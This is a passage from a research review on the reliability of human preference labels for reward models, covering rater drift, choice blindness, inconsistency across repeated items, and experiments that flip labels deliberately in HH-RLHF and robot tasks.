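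This explanation fits the numbers poorly. If it were right, agreement should decline gradually as the gap grows, but kappa was the same for gaps of a few minutes as for gaps of several hours. It's also odd that the raters labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another and only 120 between one minute and an hour apart. At ten seconds a tweet, people who start together but differ in speed by 10% are a minute apart after about 60 tweets. To stay within a minute of each other for hundreds of tweets, they would probably have to be working together.

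Raters in the same room or on the same call could have discussed a tweet, even though the software hid their labels from one another and the researchers describe the work as independent. A kappa of 0.98 means about 98% agreement, which is remarkably high for material the researchers call ambiguous. If the raters did confer, shared sessions would raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

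The time gaps grew in the same batches in which agreement fell, averaging less than a day in the first two batches and more than 20 days in the seventh. Anything else that changed between March and May, such as fatigue, drift or harder tweets, could therefore produce the same pattern. The researchers link the growing gaps to the university calendar, since the fifth batch coincided with end-of-quarter tests and the seventh ran into the end of the semester. But a student with exams may both postpone the work and do it less carefully. In that case, a 48-hour deadline would shorten the gaps without improving the labels, and might make a busy student more careless.

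Even if drift caused the decline, the time between labels wouldn't necessarily matter. Suppose each rater drifts independently from the standard they agreed on in training. Two raters who label a tweet in week ten have both had ten weeks to drift, whether they label it in the same minute or days apart. The time between labels matters only if raters' standards move together, for example because they read the same news.

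A better use of the published timestamps would be to compare short and long gaps within a single batch. Calculating agreement for each pair of raters would also help show whether one person caused most of the decline. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), raw agreement fell to 39% in the third round of labelling, after a new rater joined. The new rater found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two returning raters. Someone who saw only the batch average could have mistaken this difference for fatigue.

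### How to separate fatigue, drift and harder items

Researchers can check whether a rater's standard has changed by showing them an old item again without telling them. How often the two labels match is called test–retest agreement, and it doesn't depend on what other raters do. But a changed label isn't necessarily a sign of drift. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's warning that repeated labels also reflect carelessness, distraction and the tendency to relax standards when tired.

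The timing and direction of the changes can help. A project like the Setswana one could assign tweets to batches at random, then hide some tweets from the first batch in every later batch, both early and late in a session. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Old tweets early in a session | Old tweets late in a session | New tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Labels mostly unchanged | More labels change | Agreement falls during a session and recovers after rest |
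| Label drift | Labels change in a consistent direction | The same change | Agreement falls if raters drift apart |
| Harder tweets | Labels mostly unchanged | Labels mostly unchanged | Agreement falls in the harder batches |

Rest can help distinguish fatigue from a changed standard, because it should reverse only the fatigue. But a drop in agreement may have several causes, since a long project can both tire raters and change what they notice.

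The Setswana researchers recommend a simpler check, in which raters relabel a few practice tweets at the start of each batch. This could catch drift early, but it would reveal little about fatigue because raters would be fresh. They might also remember the answers they agreed on when discussing those tweets in training.

### Eighty hidden repeats

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used hidden repeats to check for drift in their study of whether the phrase "rather than" annoys readers. The phrase has become much more common in papers about language processing. Two of the researchers, A1 and A2, each judged 1,000 uses from papers published in 2019 and 2026, marking each use as annoying, legitimate or unsure.

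They did the work in two batches on different days. The items came in random order, with the year and source hidden. In each batch, 40 items from early in the order appeared again later under new identifiers. A1 gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80 repeated items, and A2 to 67.

Few of the changes involved the "annoying" label. A1 switched to it three times and away from it four times, while A2 switched to it twice and never away. Most of the other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". Around a fifth of the labels were unstable, but the repeats show no clear shift in either direction, which looks more like random error on borderline items than label drift.

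Even so, A2's standard may have changed between batches. A2 found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch (14 of 252) and 10.0% in the second (40 of 400), with no clear trend within either. A1's rate barely changed (11.5% and 11.6%). Both batches contained random samples of 2026 uses, so a difference in the items is an unlikely explanation. However, chance alone would produce a difference as large as A2's about one time in 20.

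The hidden repeats couldn't show whether this jump meant A2 had become easier to annoy, because each item reappeared in the same batch. The researchers would have had to repeat first-batch items in the second batch. The rates changed again in a later session with uses from other papers, when A1 found 17.9% of the 2026 uses annoying and A2 found 5.0% annoying. This comparison is rougher because the items and their mix were different, but it suggests that a rater's threshold can move in either direction from one session to the next.

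Raters' own impressions of drift may also be unreliable. In Zamaraeva and colleagues' study, A1 felt that the phrase became more annoying with repetition, yet A1's rate was flat across the two main batches. The mix of items might also cause drift. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite earlier psychological research which found that people widen a category when examples of it become rare. A rater who sees fewer bad answers as a model improves might therefore start to penalise flaws they used to ignore.

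Rating papers in random order protects some conclusions from drift. If A2 becomes stricter halfway through, this affects papers from 2019 and 2026 alike, so the comparison between them is still fairly reliable. A developer who collects labels for one model in March and another in May doesn't have this protection, but could get it by mixing outputs from both models into each session.

Hidden repeats of preference pairs should also reverse the order of the two answers. Otherwise, a rater who always picks the answer on the left would appear perfectly consistent. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reversed the order in its hidden repeats when raters scored the similarity of two responses from 1 to 5. After a delay, every repeated score was within one point of the original. But the raters agreed much less with one another, especially about similarity of meaning,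 so each was applying a fairly stable standard that the others didn't share.

### When a new standard is a better one

Raters' standards can change without getting worse. In a study by Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, 25 people looked for manipulation and other forms of social influence in dialogues. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again from scratch. They averaged 5.9 minutes per text the second time, down from 6.6. The psychologists and communication experts among them also named more possible consequences of giving in to the influence, 3.3 per text, up from 2.3.

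Markiewicz and colleagues interpret this as growing competence, particularly among the experts. They had no correct answers to check this against, and raters may find more to say about a text simply because they have seen it before. But if the interpretation is right, the early labels are less reliable, and a developer who corrected the later ones to match the original standard would make the data worse.

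Some parts of a judgement may also drift more than others. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, they divided the text in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. A study of one expert can only illustrate the possibility, but a preference rater might notice the same differences between two answers as before and weigh them differently.

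### The rater state hypothesis

If raters drift in different directions, their errors partly cancel, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strain from the work might shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Many raters work for the same contractors, on similar schedules and with similar material. The researchers suggest that distressed raters would come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support.

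This is a hypothesis, and no preference data supports it. There is good evidence of psychological strain among content moderators and people who label harmful material, but little about people who compare AI outputs. It isn't known how often the same workers do both jobs, or whether strain changes which output they prefer.

The proposal extends the Bradley–Terry model by letting scores depend on the rater's state, which includes mood and attention. If an output A has a score of s_k(A) when the rater is in state k, then

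P_k(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_k(B) − s_k(A)))

The reward model learns from labels given in many states. If q_k is the share of labels given in state k, the probability it learns is the weighted average

P̄(A preferred to B) = Σ q_k × P_k(A preferred to B)

Suppose raters under strain give a fraction f of the labels, and strain raises the probability that they choose A from p₀ to p₀ + δ. The average is then

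P̄ = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f × δ

In one of the paper's examples, 20% of labels come from strained raters and δ is 0.15. If the two outputs would otherwise be equally popular, people choose A 53% of the time. Collecting more labels makes the estimate of this 53% more precise but doesn't remove the shift. The shift would cancel if, for instance, another 20% of labels came from raters whose mood made them 15 points less likely to choose A, but it doesn't cancel when one kind of state is more common or has a stronger effect.

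This can happen even if the raters don't influence one another. In this model, similarity between raters leaves the average shift unchanged but makes it harder to detect. The paper uses a standard formula for clustered data, which divides the number of raters by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ, where n is the cluster size and ρ is the correlation within each cluster. With 1,000 raters in clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so their labels carry as much information as those of about 48 independent raters. The standard error is then about seven percentage points, more than twice the three-point shift.

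The value of f also depends on when the developer collects the labels. A stressful month may have little effect on a year's average, but it could affect most of the labels in a dataset collected entirely during that month.

A shift from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two reward scores. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise about 3.3-fold. The values of f, δ and λ here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the correlation between preference raters either.

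### Five predictions and an audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

- Raters increasingly prefer unconditional emotional support as they see more distressing content.
- A model trained on their labels shows this style most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on those emotional prompts and are similar on neutral ones.
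- When a user is distressed, an affected model spends more of its reply validating their feelings and less suggesting help or ways to cope.
- When a prompt could call for either support or a refusal, such as one that mentions suicidal thoughts, an affected model tends to offer support instead of a standard refusal.

Only the first prediction is about raters' choices, and testing it requires records that AI companies keep private. The others are about how finished models behave, which can have many causes. The researchers acknowledge that a company may have wanted a warmer model, or that a system prompt may have changed its tone.

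Their proposed audit uses 200 prompts, with 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral topics and borderline safety cases. Each model answers every prompt at least five times. Software then measures features such as how early the replies validate the user's feelings and how often they do so compared with suggesting help.

They plan to pilot these measures on three successive training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an openly available model. This can show whether the measures are reliable and whether the style changes during training. The researchers acknowledge that the pilot can't test the effect of strain on raters, because GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for the new comparisons used in training.

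Companies could test the first prediction more directly with their own records. If distressing preference prompts cause the shift, raters' choices should change within a session as they see more of these prompts. If the strain comes from earlier work on harmful content, the shift should appear after a rater moves from that work to comparing outputs. The hypothesis would be weaker if choices stayed stable after accounting for the topic, the model version and changes to the guidelines.

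Even a clear trend could have another cause, because people who keep doing distressing work may differ from those who leave. A stronger test would randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral material, then give both groups the same preference pairs, including some they had judged before the assignment, without telling them which were repeats. If only the group given distressing material moved towards preferring emotional support, strain would be a much more likely explanation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled experiments with induced stress, but note that these would need ethical review because they could retraumatise people.

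## Raters who do not recognise or repeat their own choices

On some comparisons, raters may have no settled view and pick an answer only because the task requires it. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) looked for signs of this by secretly swapping people's choices and asking them to explain what they had supposedly chosen.

### Four swaps in 20 comparisons

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each read 20 short conversations from HH-RLHF and picked the better of two responses shown side by side. After half of these choices, Wu asked them to explain their choice in writing on a new page. The page showed only one response, without an A or B label, under the words "You selected this response as the better one." Four times per person, this was the response they had rejected.

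A swap counted as detected only if the person wrote in their explanation that they hadn't selected that response. That happened in 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 people, 39 never objected. Their explanations for swapped choices were about as long as those for real ones, and took about as long to write.

Psychologists call this effect choice blindness. Wu cites a 2005 experiment in which people chose between faces and noticed only 13% of swaps. In a later study of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and half of the reversals, perhaps because they already had firmer views.

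One of Wu's participants compared two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised it as specific and accurate.

Most explanations were not like this. Wu had language models sort all 200 by what they referred to:

| What the explanation referred to | Swaps | Share |
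|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| Details of the response the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details of the response on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

A second round of checks moved 13 explanations to another category, so the boundaries between categories are slightly uncertain. But the 42 explanations that drew on the swapped text are good evidence that people can sincerely defend a choice they never made. Some developers ask raters for written reasons to check that they are working carefully, but even a specific and sensible reason doesn't show what led to the choice, because the rater may have thought of it afterwards.

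In the 69 explanations that drew on the original response, however, raters described what they had liked about it while a different response was on the screen. They seem to have remembered their reasons rather than reread the page. Excluding objections and vague answers, 62% of explanations matched the original choice.

### Why an unnoticed swap doesn't make the choice arbitrary

Eleven people objected to the swaps at least once, and another nine never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. A paid worker who notices a swap may say nothing because they are reluctant to tell an employer that the website is broken, or because they assume they clicked on the wrong response.

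Other raters may have seen little difference between the two responses. Wu removed nearly identical pairs, but the filter could still let through responses that shared almost 90% of their text. A rater who found both about equally good would have no strong reason to object when told that they had picked the other one.

A rater can have a good reason for a choice and still not remember making it. A teacher who compares 20 pairs of essays might choose well every time, yet fail to recognise one of the chosen essays when shown it alone a moment later. The participants could see both responses when they chose, but not when they explained their choices.

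Wu argues that a swap corrupts the training signal equally whether people miss it or notice it and say nothing. But in ordinary labelling nobody swaps anything, and the platform records the choice when the rater clicks. The experiment is more relevant to data-handling errors, such as a scoring bug Wu mentions in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data months after its release. If a similar bug reversed a rater's choices and the platform then asked the rater to confirm them, most of the errors would probably remain. The rater's later choices might change too, since in research Wu cites, swapped preferences carried over into subsequent decisions.

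The study's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels only 56.1% of the time, which is more informative about the quality of the original choices. If those labels are right 75% of the time and the errors are independent, the participants were right about 62% of the time (0.75 × 0.62 + 0.25 × 0.38 ≈ 0.56). That is a lot of noise, but some of it may come from people who consistently want something different from the original raters. To find out whether a choice was arbitrary, a researcher has to show the same person the same pair again, which Wu leaves for future work.

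### The same pair, three days later

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and chose the same answer in 51 of them (68%). Each comparison was between two answers to a question the person had previously asked ChatGPT, and one of the answers drew on stored information about that person.

Raters chose the same answer again 34 times out of 46 (74%) when they had originally called it "much better", and 17 times out of 29 (59%) when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers responded by testing their reward models only on strong preferences. One would expect raters to repeat strong preferences more often, but with so few comparisons the difference could easily be chance. The overall rate, 51 out of 75 (68%), is also uncertain, and the true rate could be anywhere from the high fifties to the high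 seventies.

Still, 68% is low given that participants were judging answers to their own questions and the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. Some of the other 24 comparisons may have been ties the second time rather than reversals, since the scale allowed "about the same".

Suppose a rater has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it with probability p, independently each time. Two choices on the same pair then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 68% agreement gives p = 0.8, and each label would differ from the rater's usual choice 20% of the time. But a rater who never changes their mind on 36% of pairs and chooses at random between the two responses on the other 64% would also agree with themselves 68% of the time (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). Showing each pair a third time wouldn't help to tell these raters apart, because both would give the same answer all three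 times on 52% of pairs. A fourth showing would help only slightly, because the first rater would give the same answer all four times on 41% of pairs and the second on 44%.

If two raters had identical preferences but each independently chose against them 20% of the time, they would agree on 68% of pairs. That is between the agreement rates reported for HH-RLHF (63%) and InstructGPT (72.6%). The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but much of the disagreement between raters could come from each rater's own inconsistency.

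### No preference, or one built on the spot?

Ghafouri and colleagues use survey research to explain why people's answers change. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same policy questions at different times, many of their answers were nearly uncorrelated. He called these answers non-attitudes. People without an opinion may still answer, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers.

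The psychologist Paul Slovic argued instead that people often construct a preference when asked for one. This would explain why people sometimes choose one option over another but give the rejected option a higher score. The political scientist John Zaller described how this might work. A person holds many considerations about an issue, some of them conflicting, and answers according to whichever come to mind, so the answer can change when different ones do.

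Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas into four types of response, each with a test and a recommended treatment:

| Type | What the label reflects | Test | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task requires an answer | Repeat the same item later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Whatever considerations come to mind | Change the wording but not the meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
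| Measurement artifact | A misread task or a faulty question | Look for illogical answers, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the question or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A stable view | The answer passes the other tests | Train on it |

How researchers treat inconsistent labels matters because different types of inconsistency produce different errors. If raters have no preference and choose at random, their labels add noise but don't favour either output on average. If each rater samples from their own considerations, averaging many labels can show which output they tend to prefer. But if the wording of the question brings the same consideration to everyone's mind, the error is systematic and averaging won't remove it.

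The tests separate the types less neatly than the table suggests. In Zaller's account, a constructed preference can change when the same question comes up again, so it may also fail the test for non-attitudes, which leaves the same difficulty as with the two hypothetical raters above. A rater's answers can also be stable without being good. A rater who is always swayed by a confident tone would pass every test, as would one who consistently takes "helpful" to mean something the developer didn't intend.

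### Did the matched items deserve the same score?

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets, neither designed for that purpose. The first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), contains survey answers from 1,500 people and 8,011 conversations between them and 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers at each turn.

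Ghafouri and colleagues found similar prompts using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They counted two prompts as a match if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM, or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same prompt twice. They called a matched pair inconsistent if the same rater's scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the usual differences within a rater.

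The main results look alarming:

| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Raters with at least one | Average gap in those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 (19.9%) | 103 (26.6%) | 34 points |
| PluriHarms | 14 (100%) | 91 (91%) | 42 points |

However, the appendices to the paper's latest version show that many of these pairs weren't repeats. In PRISM, almost all of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. In the rest, the rater may have given different scores because one answer was better.

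A larger count in the same appendices raises a similar doubt. Of 43,933 PRISM pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9, 54.9% were inconsistent. The rate was almost the same at thresholds of 0.6 (54.0%) and 1 (54.8%). If the gaps came from people changing their minds about the same content, closer matches should have lowered the rate. They didn't, which suggests the scores depended on something the matching ignored, such as the quality of the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues instead present the stable rate as a sign that the result is robust.

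The strictest comparison covered 44 pairs with the same prompt, answer and model. The researchers classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In the most striking case, one rater gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.

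The researchers describe these as ratings from different occasions, but some of the examples make this hard to believe. One rater thanked a model for its advice and scored the same reply, which mentioned tips on investing money, at both 100 and 50. It seems unlikely that the rater sent the same thanks in two conversations and got the same reply word for word. More likely, the model produced two identical replies in a single turn and the rater scored them side by side. The different scores would still be odd, but they wouldn't show that the rater's opinion had changed over time. Four of the published examples include a score of exactly 50, which might mean that the rater never moved the slider, if it started in the middle.

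The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement. All 44 pairs had failed the same test, so the researchers sorted them largely by whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about. They then argue that the categories are meaningful because every inconsistent rating of a generic exchange was classed as a non-attitude. This is close to circular, because generic content was one of the signs they used to identify a non-attitude.

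Even a real change in score doesn't always change a preference label. A rater who scores an answer 87 one day and 54 the next may prefer it to the alternative both times. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their scale adds some noise within each person's scores, since using it takes more effort than choosing between two answers.

### Seven pairs of harmful requests

The matching problem is worse in *PluriHarms*. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. They selected 150 prompts, at most two from each set, and asked 100 people to score how harmful each one was. Two similar prompts may therefore differ because the researchers wanted them to deserve different scores.

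The detailed analysis covers seven pairs of prompts, only three of which Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent. In one of the other pairs, both prompts are about how to gain children's trust online, but one concerns children under 12 and the other teenagers. The researchers expected raters to find the first more harmful, yet in the main results a rater who scored it at least 15 points higher counts as inconsistent. Across the seven pairs, there were 240 score differences of at least 15 points, and about 106 of them went in the direction the researchers considered correct.

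The 100% figure also sounds more dramatic than it is, because one rater out of 100 seems to have been enough for a pair to be counted as inconsistent. For example, two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs counted as inconsistent, although 89% of raters scored them within 15 points of each other.

The three equivalent pairs are better evidence of sensitivity to wording. On these, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The first request scored 15 points higher on average, so the wording seems to have moved raters in the same direction.

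The second pair concerns reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws. 22% of raters gave the two prompts scores more than 30 points apart, but these differences mostly cancelled out, so the average scores were almost equal (48 and 49). The prompts may not be equivalent, though, because only one specifies that the flaws won't be exploited. By the researchers' criteria, a stated intention to avoid harm should lower the score.

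### Removing the inconsistent raters

To study how inconsistency affects the averages, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random groups of the same rater's scores. They take a ratio near 1, where scores vary as much within a theme as in a random group, as a sign of weak or absent preferences.

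But each theme can include both mild and severe requests. Someone who judges every prompt by how dangerous it is, regardless of theme, could have a ratio near 1 and still give the same scores a month later. Someone who gives a very high score to anything that mentions self-harm would look more consistent. The less consistent half of the raters may have given lower harm scores partly because they were distinguishing between mild and severe requests. The measure includes no repeated items, so it can't be used to separate this from instability.

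Removing these raters also seems to reverse fewer verdicts than the 18.6% given in the main text. In the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict on whether a prompt scored above 50. Keeping only the more consistent raters reversed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and keeping only the less consistent raters reversed it on 11 prompts. The main text may have added the two results, which total 28 prompts, or 18.7%.

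Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters this way would improve a reward model. The filtering removes raters who tend to give lower harm scores, so it would probably make the model stricter even if the remaining labels were no more reliable.

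## What wrong labels do to a reward model: experiments with deliberate errors

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a real preference dataset are wrong, so researchers study the effect of errors by reversing some labels on purpose and comparing the resulting reward models. Reward models tolerate random reversals fairly well, but the results are less predictable when the errors follow a pattern, even with training methods designed to handle noise.

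### How random flips change the scores

Suppose a fraction p of people would choose A over B if they made no mistakes, and each label then flips with probability e. A label for A is either a choice of A that didn't flip or a choice of B that did, so the share of labels for A is

(1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = (1 − 2e) × p + e

If p is 0.9 and e is 0.2, this gives 0.74. Most labels still favour A, so a reward model with enough data still scores A higher. But the Bradley–Terry gap between the scores falls from ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, to ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05.

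| Share who would choose A | Score gap, no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |

Flipping labels doesn't change the order of the rewards as long as the flip rate e is below 0.5, but it shrinks large gaps the most. Without flipped labels, the reward gap for a 99% preference is more than twice the gap for a 90% preference. When 20% of labels are flipped, it is only about 30% larger.

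Developers can partly compensate for smaller gaps by weakening the penalty that keeps the system close to its starting model. They can also buy more labels. If e is the flip rate, they need 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to detect a slight preference with the same confidence. That is about 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

Unequal flip rates are harder to fix. If 20% of the labels are flipped for a pair with a 90% preference and none are flipped for a pair with an 80% preference, the weaker preference gets the larger reward gap (1.39 against 1.05). If most labels for some kind of pair are wrong, e is above 0.5 and the order reverses, and collecting more labels doesn't correct it.

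### Reversing up to half of HH-RLHF

Wu, who also ran the swapped-choice experiment, reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs. He trained reward models based on DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) on the resulting datasets, repeating each training run three or five times. He tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

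The average margin (the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's) halved when about 16% of the labels were flipped for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. But the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% flipped, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

This is roughly what the formula predicts, since random flips shrink the gaps before they change the order. The larger model fits the prediction less well. A reward model that matched the observed choices exactly would lose half its margin at a flip rate of 25% or lower, because small gaps shrink by a factor of 1 − 2e and large gaps shrink faster. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, but the two models also differ in design and training settings. Each halving point also comes from a curve fitted to only five flip rates.

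Wu estimates that 10–15% of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong before he added errors, but the earlier estimate from rater agreement was about 25%. If 25% is right, reversing 16% of the labels at random raises the error rate to about 33%, because some of the reversals correct existing errors.

Errors in the test labels also make the damage look smaller than it is. If 25% of them are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes, a reward model that is right with probability m matches the label with probability 0.75m + 0.25(1 − m), or 0.25 + 0.5m. Each point of real accuracy lost lowers measured accuracy by half a point, so the 4.5-point drop would be a real drop of nine points. A developer who tracks only accuracy on held-out labels could easily miss this.

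Wrong labels made the smaller model less certain. When trained on the original labels, it made confident, correct predictions for 39% of the test pairs. With half the labels flipped, it made almost none, but confident wrong predictions didn't become more common.

A larger reward model also remained fairly accurate despite random label errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences*, a 2026 paper, reports on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2 and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original labels, 75.7% when half the labels were random, and 53.2% when all of them were. About half of the random labels would be correct by chance, so randomizing half the labels is similar to flipping 25% of them.

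### Close pairs and long answers

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong. In one version he reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest margins, and in another the 30% with the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left most of the reward signal intact, but reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. With the close pairs reversed, the smaller model disagreed with its counterpart trained on the original labels on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after reversing the clear pairs and 20% after reversing the same share at random.

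If this holds generally, it is a problem, because raters presumably get close pairs wrong most often. But the result is surprising, because reversing the labels should do much more harm when the preference is strong. If 55% of people prefer A, reversing every label changes the score gap from 0.2 to −0.2, whereas if 90% prefer A, the gap changes from 2.2 to −2.2. Possibly the remaining pairs contain plenty of other evidence about obvious differences but little about subtle ones. It would be good to repeat the experiment on another dataset before relying on the result.

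Random flips also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% flips and 0.29 with 30%. This may be because almost every pair differs in length, so the reward model can learn the effect of length from many labels, and the flips average out. A particular kind of factual error appears in far fewer pairs, so flips can obscure its effect more easily. If so, random label errors can produce a systematic bias in the reward model, even when raters haven't started to use length as a shortcut.

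With 50% of the labels flipped, the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.39. Wu's conclusion that a model trained on pure noise orders responses by length is too strong, since a correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the order unexplained.

### Choosing the best of 64 answers

A reward model with smaller margins might still be good enough to improve a system. To test this, Wu used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. He had a small Gemma model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and had each reward model pick from sets of one to 64 answers. He treated the reward model trained on the original labels as the gold standard and used it to score the chosen answers.

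Selecting answers with the original-label model raised the gold score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and essentially disappeared at 50%. Yet each corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would think selection was working.

The top score in this test would tend to rise even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of two. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. The developer can't tell from the reward model's own score whether the answers are getting better, so a separate check is needed.

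The gold model isn't very good, because it learned from HH-RLHF's noisy labels and its scores rise with length. If both models overrate long answers, choosing longer ones counts as an improvement. The 0.335 gain is also partly guaranteed, because a model trained on the original labels scored choices made by the same kind of model. The test is better evidence that corrupted models stop agreeing with the original model than that answers become worse for people.

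Wu didn't train a language model on the corrupted scores. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) comes closer to doing so by training language models on flipped labels with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model, and scores an answer by how much its probability has changed since training began. On HH-RLHF, a 3-billion-parameter model's evaluation score rose from 58.2 to 63.9 over successive rounds with the original labels, but reached only 53.2 when 30% of the labels were flipped.

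### Simulated robots and errors with a pattern

Real raters don't make mistakes at random. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested what happens when the chance of an error depends on what the rater is comparing. The researchers used simulated robots because the true reward is known, so a program could label pairs of movement clips correctly and then reverse 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the labels. The main tasks were making a two-legged Walker and a four-legged Quadruped walk, and making a two-legged HalfCheetah run.

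They compared uniform random errors with several kinds that follow a pattern:

- Similarity errors affect the clips that are most alike. The researchers measured this by the distance between the raw recordings, or between compressed versions produced by a neural network.
- Feature-size errors depend on how much two clips differ in the average size of some feature. In the main tasks this was the torque at the joints, because strong torques can make movement look unstable and hard to judge.
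- Uncertainty errors affect the pairs to which the current reward model gives the closest total scores.
- Hybrid errors affect pairs with a high value of α × (similarity or feature-size score) + (1 − α) × (uncertainty score), where α sets the balance.

They also tried adversarial errors, which target the labels that a noise filter is least likely to catch. The filter was part of RIME, a training method that compares each label with the reward model's prediction, keeps labels close to that prediction, and reverses some of those that strongly contradict it.

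RIME usually did worse with patterned errors than with the same number of uniform ones. Its average final score was lower in 65 of 96 comparisons, including 20 of 24 at the 10% error rate. Hybrid errors were often the most harmful. However, for the hybrid of feature size and uncertainty, Li and colleagues tried several values of α and picked one for each task and error rate, which probably makes these errors look worse than a fixed value would.

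They also tested PEBBLE, RUNE and SURF, three methods without a noise filter, and concluded that such methods can beat RIME in most settings. Their table of final scores shows more mixed results. It covers uniform errors and seven patterned kinds, each at four error rates.

| Task | RIME had the best score of all four methods | RIME beat PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 6 of 32 settings | 13 of 32 |
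| Walker | 16 of 32 | 21 of 32 |
| Quadruped | 23 of 32 | 28 of 32 |

The filter therefore helped more often than not on two tasks and hurt on the third. The paper's text is harsher, and says RIME failed to come first in 94% of HalfCheetah cases, 63% of Walker cases and 56% of Quadruped cases. By final score, the figures are 81%, 50% and 28%. (The researchers may have judged the whole learning curve instead.)

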